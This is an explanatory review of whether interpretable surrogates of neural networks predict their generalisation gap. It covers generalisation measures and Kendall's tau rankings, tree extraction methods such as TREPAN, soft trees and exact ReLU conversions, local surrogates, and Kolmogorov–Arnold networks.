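# Do interpretable surrogate models of neural networks predict their generalisation?

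## What would it mean for a surrogate model to predict generalisation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. During training, an optimisation procedure compares the network's outputs with the known answers for a set of examples and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the mismatch. People usually train a network to use it on other inputs, which nobody has labelled yet, and its generalisation is how well it does on those inputs.

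A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a trained network. The usual example is a decision tree, which applies a sequence of tests to the input that a person can follow one at a time, such as whether a pixel is darker than some threshold. Researchers build surrogates mainly to see how a network decides. Whether a surrogate also helps predict how the network will perform on new data depends largely on what "predict" means.

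### Training error, test error and the gap

Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share for examples that the developers kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so a network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 13% of its test images has a gap of 12 percentage points. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) gives the textbook account, in which training error keeps falling as a model gains parameters, while test error falls at first and then rises. Test error rises because the model has begun to overfit, which means fitting accidents of its particular training sample.

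Training error alone is a poor guide to the gap. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) reports that two networks with the same architecture and regularisation (methods meant to limit overfitting), both with 100% training accuracy, can differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy, depending on choices such as the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. When training error is zero, the gap equals the test error, and most of the studies below use networks whose training error is zero or almost zero.

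All of this assumes in-distribution test data, meaning data from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data. Rohlfs gives the example of a picture of a lion on a city block, which any person recognises but some popular image classifiers get wrong. A model can have a small gap on in-distribution data and still perform very poorly on out-of-distribution data, so evidence about its performance on one does not apply to the other without further argument.

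### Surrogates, readable architectures and fidelity

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, reserve "transparency" for models whose structure a person can inspect directly, such as decision trees and short lists of rules, and "explainability" for techniques that account for a model's outputs after the fact, including surrogates. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is designed to be transparent. Each of its connections carries a learned function of one variable, which a researcher can plot, and these functions are part of the computation that produces the answer. A surrogate is a separate model from the network it explains, so a finding about the surrogate may not hold for the network.

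A global surrogate approximates the network over the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it only near one input. For example, a simple weighted sum might explain why one loan application was refused. The generalisation gap is an average over an entire distribution, so a single local surrogate is almost no help in predicting it, however accurate it is near its own input.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces the network's mistakes too. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test inputs and a decision tree agrees with it on 95 of them. The tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if the network is right on all five inputs where they disagree, to 95%, if the tree is right on all five.

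If the network has zero training error, a surrogate's fidelity on the training set is the same as its training accuracy, and it provides no information about other inputs. Fidelity on new inputs can be measured without true labels, because it requires only the inputs and access to the network.

On many real tasks, several models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features or structures. Vidal and Ferry, following the statistician Leo Breiman, call this the Rashomon effect. A surrogate as accurate as the network may therefore rely on different features or structures than the network does, and may fail on different inputs.

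### Ranking, bounding and forecasting

"Predicts generalisation" can mean that some property of the surrogates, such as the number of leaves (end points) in each extracted tree, ranks a set of trained networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Testing this requires many networks, trained in varied ways, with measured gaps. A successful ranking doesn't give the error rate of any network, so even the top-ranked one may generalise poorly.

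A bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, a network's test error is no larger than a figure calculated from the training data and the model. The evidence for this kind of prediction is a proof whose assumptions hold in the case at hand, and the figure must be low enough to be informative. Theorists call a bound of 100% error or more vacuous, because it holds for every network. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) judged almost all the bounds then available to be vacuous on current deep-learning tasks.

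A forecast specifies new inputs, or a kind of input, and states in advance what the network will output on them or where it will be wrong. We can test forecasts by comparing them with the outcomes and with a simple baseline, such as predicting that the network will be as accurate as usual everywhere. Forecasting the network's outputs is a different task from forecasting its errors, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity on the new inputs reproduces the outputs exactly but doesn't show whether they are correct. Since anyone who has both the network and an input can just run the network, forecasts of outputs are most useful for inputs that nobody has collected yet.

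Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a theorem might give upper bounds of 40% and 30% for two networks whose test errors are 5% and 10% respectively. Both bounds are valid, but ranking the networks by them gives the wrong order.

A calculation that uses labelled test data does not forecast the generalisation gap, because the gap can already be found by subtraction. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues exclude validation data (labelled examples held out from training) from any measure they test. Using the labels does not guarantee an explanation either. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that the average error on held-out data is a sharp estimate of a network's true error but explains almost nothing, because it depends on every detail of the weights and the data. A surrogate examined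 with the test labels can explain more than the average does. It might show, for instance, that most of the errors fall in one branch of a tree, but this would explain a gap that is already known. To turn the explanation into a forecast, a researcher would have to fix a rule on some networks and then apply it to others without using their test labels.

### Scoring a ranking

The standard score for a ranking is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, written τ. It looks at every pair of networks and asks whether the proposed measure and the gap order the pair the same way:

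τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose four networks have generalisation gaps of 2, 5, 9 and 14 points, and the trees extracted from them have 11, 17, 14 and 20 leaves. In five of the six pairs of networks, the one with the larger gap also has the larger tree. The exception is the pair with gaps of 5 and 9 points, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

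That score is very weak evidence because it comes from only four networks, and a serious test needs far more. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have at most one pair wrong, so a measure with no connection to generalisation would score 0.67 or better one time in six.

If deeper networks, those with more layers, happen to generalise better in some collection, a measure that only tracks depth will correlate with the gap but add nothing to the layer count. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare networks within small groups whose members differ in only one training setting, compute τ inside each group, and average the results over groups and then over settings. They call this average Ψ. In their collection, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and ordered networks of equal depth at random would have τ = 0.362 and Ψ = 0.11.

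### What the large comparisons found

Their 2019 study was the first at this scale. The main collection came from the 2,187 possible combinations of three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width). All the networks were convolutional, a design for images, and those in the main collection learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Repetitions and SVHN, a second dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. Each network was trained until its training loss reached a fixed value. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the loss itself would have predicted the generalisation gap.

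The study scored more than 40 measures. The scores below are for a few of them and for a benchmark that the researchers made by adding random noise (standard deviation 0.02, or two percentage points) to the true gap.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of the true gap | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
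| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness describes how small a change to the weights, in the worst direction, is enough to damage performance on the training set. The path norm adds together the strength of all routes through the network from input to output. The spectral bound is built from the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input. It comes from a theorem in which smaller values imply better generalisation, but in these networks smaller values went with larger gaps. So a quantity can be proven to limit the error and still rank networks poorly. In the benchmark row, even a close approximation to the right answer reaches only 0.487 within groups, because many of the networks being compared hardly differ.

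Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good mean can hide cases in which a measure is reliably wrong. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst failure. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, formed pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, repeated each configuration with ten random seeds, and discarded comparisons in which the difference in gap was within the noise. They scored each measure by its sign-error, the share of comparisons it puts in the wrong order (one in six for the four networks above). Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million evaluations, each measure was wrong for every seed on at least one pair of configurations.

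Most measures correctly tracked changes in the amount of training data, but many failed when depth changed. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons passed the noise filter. Without the filter, many of the width results in an average would have been close to random.

The same paper gives a small example of how a measure can track the gap without causing it. A linear classifier divides its inputs with a flat boundary, and its error depends only on where that boundary lies. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't move the boundary. Yet a standard bound for such classifiers depends on the size of the weights, because under one training rule that size reflects how cleanly the data separate. This relationship no longer holds if the weights are changed after training. The size of an extracted tree could similarly track the gap without causing it.

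The 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested measures of generalisation on collections of networks that entrants had not seen. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers withheld the optimiser. They scored each entry by conditional mutual information, which is how much the measure's ordering of two networks reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap when some training settings are already known. The score used the least favourable choice of known settings, so a measure that only tracked network depth would score zero.

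*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. The first was the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how tightly the network's internal representations of each class cluster and how far apart the clusters lie. The second was the network's error on blends of two training images from the same class. Neither calculation uses test data. On the four final collections the entry scored 43.99, 12.59, 9.24 and 25.86, where 100 would presumably mean that the measure predicted the outcome of every comparison. It scored 0.00 on one of the two practice collections, which contained CIFAR-10 networks. Natekar and Sharma conclude that such measures predict generalisation across a wide range of architectures and settings. The scores support only the weaker claim that a measure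 can give information about the generalisation gap in one family of networks and almost none in another.

Later work has been more critical. According to Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, Gastpar and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if small changes in training that barely affect test error can greatly change the measure. Their main example is the path norm, one of the better performers of 2019. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing, the path norm began near 100,000 under one optimiser and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Cutting that optimiser's learning rate tenfold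 raised the path norm above 100,000. Test error barely changed.

A second candidate, from the PAC-Bayes family of bounds (which are based on how far a trained network has moved from a starting guess), was more robust to changes of optimiser but gave nearly the same values for three datasets of plainly different difficulty. The measure that did follow difficulty uses the functions a network can represent and ignores its final weights. Zhang and Louis calculate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can itself serve as a surrogate. However, this measure cannot capture the effects of the training procedure.

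Surrogates fitted only to a network's outputs have an advantage over measures based on the size of its weights. Some changes to the weights can make such a measure grow enormously while leaving every output the same, so the surrogate would not change. But the researcher still has to choose how deep a surrogate tree may grow and which inputs to use to fit it. For tree size to rank networks by generalisation, the ranking has to survive changes in those choices as well as changes in how the networks were trained.

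## How is a decision tree extracted from a neural network, and what does it show?

Researchers extract a decision tree from a trained network either by fitting a tree to the network's outputs on a sample of inputs or by rewriting the network's arithmetic as a sequence of tests. Vidal and Ferry call a fitted tree an empirical surrogate. It usually agrees with the network on most inputs, though the proportion depends on the sample and the size of the tree. A rewritten tree has 100% fidelity, meaning that it gives the same output as the network on every possible input, but it can be far too large to read.

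### Fitting a tree to the network's outputs

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an early fitting method, TREPAN. It uses the network only to label inputs, so it works with any architecture. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows a tree one node at a time, always expanding the node with the largest value of

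f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree would agree with the network on those inputs if it stopped at that node. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, so the node's value is 0.04. Another node receives 10% of inputs but has 50% agreement, so its value is 0.05 and TREPAN expands it first.

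Ordinary tree-learning methods run short of data in the lower parts of a tree, because each split divides the training examples among more branches. TREPAN can generate as many extra examples as it needs, because the network can label any input. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. When fewer training examples reached a node, TREPAN generated the rest by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. Because it models each feature separately, the generated inputs may not preserve correlations between features. For example, a generated patient might have a combination of age and blood pressure that hardly any real patient has.

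Each split is an "m-of-n" test, which is true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true when at least two of the three hold. TREPAN starts from the single condition that best separates the network's labels. It then tries adding conditions, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps the additions that improve the separation.

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when it is very likely that the network gives nearly all the inputs reaching that node the same label. With the published settings, it keeps querying the network until there is less than a 5% chance that fewer than 95% of those inputs share a label. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes to keep the trees readable.

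They tested TREPAN on networks with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard method. All figures below are for test data.

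| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that TREPAN extracted were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer internal nodes. The protein-coding tree had 10, compared with 155 for C4.5, but this overstates the difference in readability because an m-of-n test contains several conditions. The TREPAN tree had 36 conditions in total, against C4.5's 155. On the other three tasks, the TREPAN trees had more conditions than the C4.5 trees, about twice as many for promoters and slightly more for the other two.

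Fidelity does not measure how many of the network's errors the tree repeats. For a task with two classes, that number can be calculated from the table, because exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. On the voting data, the network misclassified 7.8% of the test examples, and the tree made the same mistake on about 6.5%, or five-sixths of the network's errors. On the promoter data, the network misclassified 9.4%, and the tree repeated the mistake on only about 3.8%. Anyone using the promoter tree to find the network's errors would therefore miss more than half of them, even though the tree agrees with the network on 86% of test examples.

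A surrogate can also match the network closely but predict the true values poorly. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs scored 0.92 for agreement with the network but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

### The choice of inputs

A fitted tree depends on which inputs the researcher sends to the network. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) give an example from credit card lending, where client records are usually confidential. They fitted a tree to a network that predicts whether a client will default, using randomly generated inputs instead of the real records. The tree predicted no default whenever the last month's payment was above 373,000, regardless of payment history. The tree's fidelity to the network was low on the real records, but someone without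 access to them could not have known this.

Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate's agreement with the network matters much more where real inputs are common than elsewhere. That is reasonable for explaining the network's usual behaviour, but less so for predicting what happens when the inputs change, because a tree fitted only where the training data lie may be badly wrong elsewhere. They avoid querying the network by training a second network on many artificial examples to convert a network's weights directly into a tree.

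### Soft trees on handwritten digits

Tests on single features suit tables of named measurements, but a single pixel of an image means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore used tests that take in the whole image. At each internal node i, a gate gives the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

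The input x is the list of pixel values. The filter w_i has one weight for each pixel, so a researcher can display it as an image. The number b_i shifts the threshold, and β controls how sharp the decision is. The probability of taking the left branch is 1 − p_i(x).

The path probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the route to it. If a route goes right at a gate with probability 0.9 and then left at a gate where the probability of going right is 0.2, its path probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each leaf stores a probability for every class, which is the same for every input that arrives there. To classify an image, Frosst and Hinton use the class probabilities of the leaf with the highest path probability, and the explanation is the sequence of filters leading to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves gave marginally better accuracy, but the explanation would then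 involve every filter in the tree.

The training loss for one image is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k

where P_ℓ(x) is the path probability of leaf ℓ, and T_k is the target probability for class k. The inner sum measures how badly the leaf's stored probabilities fit the target, and the outer sum weights each leaf by how likely the image is to reach it. (The equation printed in the paper has another logarithm around the whole sum, which would mean taking the log of a negative number. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.) Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together, whereas TREPAN settles one node before going on to the next. Frosst and Hinton also added a penalty for gates that sent nearly everything the same way, since training otherwise tended to get stuck. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree.

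On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network had a test accuracy of 99.21%. A soft tree of depth eight trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45%. The same kind of tree reached 96.76% when trained on a combination of the true labels and the network's outputs, which closed about half of the gap. On a dataset of letters described by simple numerical attributes, distillation from a group of networks with 95.9% accuracy raised the accuracy of a depth-nine tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, which closed only about a sixth of the gap.

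These are accuracies, and Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies put limits on it. With accuracies of 99.21% and 96.76%, the MNIST network and the distilled tree must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. For the letters the range is 77% to 85%. At least three-quarters of the tree's errors on MNIST must be on images that the network gets right, so they reveal little about where the network will fail.

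The filters are easier to interpret near the bottom of the tree, where few digits remain possible. Frosst and Hinton show a node in a depth-four tree that only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter detects ink in the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on positions from the board game Connect 4, the filter at the root separates games with pieces around the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

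Both findings describe a way of doing the task that works reasonably well, but neither establishes that the network does it that way. Frosst and Hinton say their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. Readability is also limited. The depth-four tree has 15 filters, but the depth-eight tree that produced the reported accuracy has 255, and each prediction passes through eight of them.

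### Rewriting a ReLU network exactly

Many networks can be converted to a tree without approximation. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Aytekin argued in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) that networks that use ReLU have exactly equivalent trees. Nguyen and colleagues had already published an algorithm for the conversion in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof of the equivalence for feedforward networks, in which information passes only from input to output.

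For a given input, each hidden unit is either on, and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or off, and outputs zero. If we know which units are on, we can write the network's output as a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. A tree can therefore test whether each unit is on, one after another, and then apply the formula for that combination.

Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units:

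h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network's output is y = h₁ − h₂, and its answer is "yes" when y is greater than zero. The equivalent tree first tests whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, which determines whether unit 1 is on. On each branch it then tests whether x₁ is greater than x₂, which determines whether unit 2 is on, so the tree has four leaves.

| x₁ + x₂ > 1? | x₁ > x₂? | Formula at the leaf | Answer |
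|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | y = 0 | No |
| No | Yes | y = x₂ − x₁ | No |
| Yes | No | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | y = 2x₂ − 1 | Yes if x₂ > 0.5 |

For example, when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, both units are on, with h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.6. The network's output is then −0.4. The formula in the last row gives the same value, 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4.

In a deeper network, the tests for the second layer depend on which first-layer units are on, so different branches need different tests. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that every test still uses a single weighted sum of the original inputs, because the tests above it on the path have already determined which earlier units are on.

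Extraction is difficult because each additional hidden unit can double the number of leaves. Ten units allow up to 1,024 leaves, 20 allow more than a million, and 40, the largest number in Craven and Shavlik's networks, allow about 1.1 trillion. The tree may need fewer leaves if some combinations of on and off units are impossible. For example, 40 straight lines divide a plane into at most 821 pieces, so a network with two inputs and one layer of 40 units needs at most 821 leaves. With 40 or more inputs, however, all 1.1 trillion combinations can occur. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, treat this growth as an advantage because their specially designed networks can represent a tree with 2^M leaves using M units.

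An exact tree is hard to read because of its tests as well as its size. Each test generally involves all the inputs at once, so a test on an MNIST image has 784 weights. A person can follow TREPAN's tests largely because they are short lists of conditions on named features.

Later work has improved the conversion without solving this problem. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) found possible gaps in the earlier mathematics, including the treatment of bias terms (the constants added to each weighted sum). They extended the proofs to convolutional and recurrent networks and wrote a more efficient algorithm. Smooth activation functions must still be approximated with straight pieces, which can make the tree much larger, and image tasks may still be too large for the algorithm. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees may be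 too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. Another approach penalises tree size while the network is being trained, so that a small tree can imitate the finished network.

An exact tree makes the same mistakes as its network, so measuring the tree's error gives no new information about how often the network will be wrong. If the tree helps to predict generalisation, it must do so through a property that is hard to see in the weights, such as how many of its leaves the data reach.

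### A shorter description, and an attempt at repair

A tree that reproduces every output contains more detail than a classifier needs. In the example above, one rule can replace the four leaves: the answer is "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ > 0.5. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) shows how to derive such rules for any fully connected ReLU network with a yes-or-no output.

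Write a for x₁ + x₂ − 1 and b for x₁ − x₂. Since max(0, a) is the larger of 0 × a and 1 × a, the network's output is

y = max over μ of [min over τ of (μa − τb)], where μ and τ are each 0 or 1

The output is positive if some choice of μ makes μa − τb positive for both values of τ. Setting μ = 0 fails, because τ = 0 then gives zero. Setting μ = 1 succeeds when a > 0 and a − b > 0, which are the two conditions in the rule. In general, a maximum becomes an OR, a minimum becomes an AND, and every layer adds another level of each. Snyder and Vishwanath also prove that the rule needs to include only the patterns of on and off units that occur along the decision boundary, where the answer changes, which can remove many terms.

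On artificial data with two inputs, a network with about 700,000 parameters was equivalent to an OR of six linear classifiers. When a straight line could separate the training classes, even networks with nine layers almost always learned a boundary very close to a straight line. Snyder and Vishwanath use the size of the circuit to bound the original network's error.

They also trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. The labels gave only these two groups, but components of the resulting circuits usually picked out individual digits. One network had overfitted badly, with 100% accuracy on the training set and 78% on the test set. Its circuit contained a component that seemed to keep 4s out of the 5–9 group. The complete network put none of the training 4s in that group, but 45% of the test 4s.

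Snyder and Vishwanath then trained a second network on the same data and with the same settings to separate 4s from the digits 5–9, and replaced the faulty component with it. The share of test 4s put in the wrong group fell from 45% to 9%, and overall test accuracy rose from 78% to 83%.

This is better evidence than a plausible-looking filter, because changing the component changed the error that the interpretation had linked to it. However, it comes from only one network, which was badly overfitted. The researchers found the fault by comparing training images with test images, and they appear to have measured the improvement on the same test images. Adding another trained network might have helped somewhat even without a correct diagnosis. The method also requires the on-and-off patterns along the decision boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath had no efficient way to calculate these from the weights,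 so they searched a grid of inputs, which is impractical when there are many inputs.

### Matching labels and matching scores

The simplified rule keeps the network's answers but discards the value of y, the score behind each answer. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, shows that the difference between answers and scores matters when a network or an ordinary tree is used to approximate the other. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and gives a fixed answer at each leaf, so it divides the input space into boxes. Kumar considers a tree that outputs 1 inside certain boxes and 0 outside them, and works out what a ReLU network with one hidden layer would need to reproduce it.

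The measure is Radon total variation, roughly the smallest total weight that such a network, however wide, needs to produce a given function. For a function of one input that is flat at both ends, it equals the total change in slope. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 in a straight line over a distance ε. The slope rises from 0 to 1/ε and then falls back to 0, for a total change of 2/ε. This is 20 when ε = 0.1 and 2,000 when ε = 0.001. For a vertical step, it is infinite. Kumar proves that Radon total variation is also infinite for trees that divide the input space into boxes, in any number of dimensions.

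Smoothing the tree makes the cost finite only in some cases. Replacing each threshold with a straight ramp gives a finite cost for one input, but generally an infinite one when the tree splits on two or more features. Replacing the thresholds with S-shaped sigmoid curves gives an infinite cost once the tree has two splits in different directions. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian gives a finite cost. Kumar's upper limit on that cost contains the factor (√2·e/σ)^d, where d is the number of inputs and σ is the width of the blur. When σ is 0.5, each additional input multiplies this factor by about 7.7, though the true cost may grow more slowly than the upper limit.

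The result is very different if the network only has to give the right labels. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 everywhere inside a box and falls away outside it. A network can represent this score with a finite sum of squared weights, and selecting the inputs that score at least 1 recovers the box exactly. The score is also close to the tree's output on average, provided that few inputs lie near the edges of the box. Making the score fall more steeply brings it closer to the tree's output, but raises the upper bound on the sum of squared weights. In an experiment with five inputs, Kumar trained networks with between 8 and 256 hidden units to recognise a box. The wider networks fitted it better, while half the sum of their squared weights rose from 24 to 375.

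These theorems are consistent with the exact conversion of networks into trees, because an exact tree has slanted tests and a formula at each leaf, while Kumar's trees have neither. The theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer and limited weights, and the obstacle could disappear for networks that are deeper or have larger weights.

A surrogate can have high fidelity on labels even when its scores differ greatly from the network's. A tree might match every label the network gives without showing which answers were close to the cut-off. This matters for predicting errors, since those answers are often less reliable.

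### Local trees and deeper networks

Matching scores is also difficult near a single input. LIME, a widely used method for fitting local surrogates, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple surrogate to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of the features. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared the weighted sum with an ordinary decision tree and with a neural decision tree, which replaces the hard thresholds with smooth gates and then adjusts them by gradient descent.

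They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 when the surrogate matches the network's outputs exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Each network had four hidden layers.

| Dataset | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
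| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree was best on seven of the eight datasets, but the simplest surrogate did much better on Ames Housing. Even the neural tree left much unexplained on several datasets. Its explanations were also less repeatable on Digits. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained the same input several times with new random copies, the neural tree's explanations had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for ordinary trees and 0.98 for weighted sums.

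In a further experiment, they added hidden layers to the network one at a time. They report that the fidelity of the weighted sum fell fastest, often to below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. Ordinary trees did somewhat better at first, then levelled off or declined after two or three layers. Neural trees kept high fidelity throughout. They attribute these results to the more curved decision boundaries of deeper networks, which hard splits on single features approximate badly.

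The decline is probably less general than they suggest. In the table above, the weighted sum scored 0.89 on Diabetes and 0.87 on Ames Housing for networks with four hidden layers, and it did not fall below 0.2 on any dataset. A simple surrogate's performance on deeper networks seems to depend heavily on the task.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did not compare fidelity with the networks' test errors, so their results do not show that networks with less faithful local trees generalise worse. A test of this would need to control for depth, since fidelity may fall as layers are added.

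## What do learnable activation functions show about what a network has learned?

Unlike a fitted tree, a plot of a learned activation function is an exact record of one step in the network's own calculation. It is harder to tell whether the curve reflects something true about the task or would reappear if the network were retrained.

### Curves at nodes and curves on connections

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the standard network of fully connected layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies an activation function A:

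output of node j = A(w_j1·x_1 + … + w_jn·x_n + b_j)

The designer usually chooses the activation function before training, but a network can also learn it along with the weights. Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2024), in *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?*, list earlier designs in which the activation function at each node is a flexible curve, some other adjustable formula, or even a small neural network. We can plot such a function, but its horizontal axis is a weighted sum of all the node's inputs. A steep rise above 2, for example, means little until we know which combinations of inputs bring the sum above 2.

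Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put the learned functions on the connections instead. Where an MLP has a single weight, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a function of one variable, and the nodes only add:

x_(l+1, j) = Σ_i φ_(l, j, i)(x_(l, i))

Here x_(l, i) is the value at node i of layer l, and φ_(l, j, i) is the function on the connection from that node to node j of the next layer. In the first layer, each function's input is one of the original features, such as a patient's age. In later layers, the input is a sum computed by the previous layer, so those functions are about as hard to interpret as functions learned at the nodes of an MLP.

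A KAN also has far more curves than a network that learns its activation functions at the nodes. A KAN layer with 22 inputs and 45 outputs has 990 curves, while the same size layer in the other network has 45 curves and 990 weights.

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957 and Vladimir Arnold refined. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain can be written as

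f(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_(q, p)(x_p)), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

This is a KAN with two layers and 2n + 1 hidden nodes. However, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that the theorem proves that the functions exist without giving a practical way to find them. The functions can also be jagged or even fractal, so most machine-learning researchers had considered the theorem useless in practice.

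Liu and colleagues allow any number of layers and nodes, and expect that most functions in science then have a smooth form. Their example is exp(sin(x_1² + x_2²) + sin(x_3² + x_4²)), which has a smooth form with three layers but possibly none with two. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a trained KAN will have readable curves.

### Splines and the grid

Each function in the original KAN is the sum of a fixed shape and a flexible one:

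φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · Σ_m c_m·B_m(x)

The first term is the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second is a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces. The B_m are bumps at fixed positions on the horizontal axis. Training adjusts their heights c_m and the two scale factors w_b and w_s.

The grid divides the range of x into G intervals. With cubic pieces, the usual choice, there are G + 3 bumps. If the range is 0 to 1 and G is 20, each interval is 0.05 wide and there are 23 bumps, each at most 0.2 wide. Changing the height of one bump therefore changes the curve only within that bump's width.

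A coarse grid smooths over sharp changes, while a very fine one lets the curve overfit. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 training points, test error was lowest at about 50 intervals and rose on finer grids. A researcher can start with a coarse grid, then refine it by fitting a finer spline to the old one, without restarting training.

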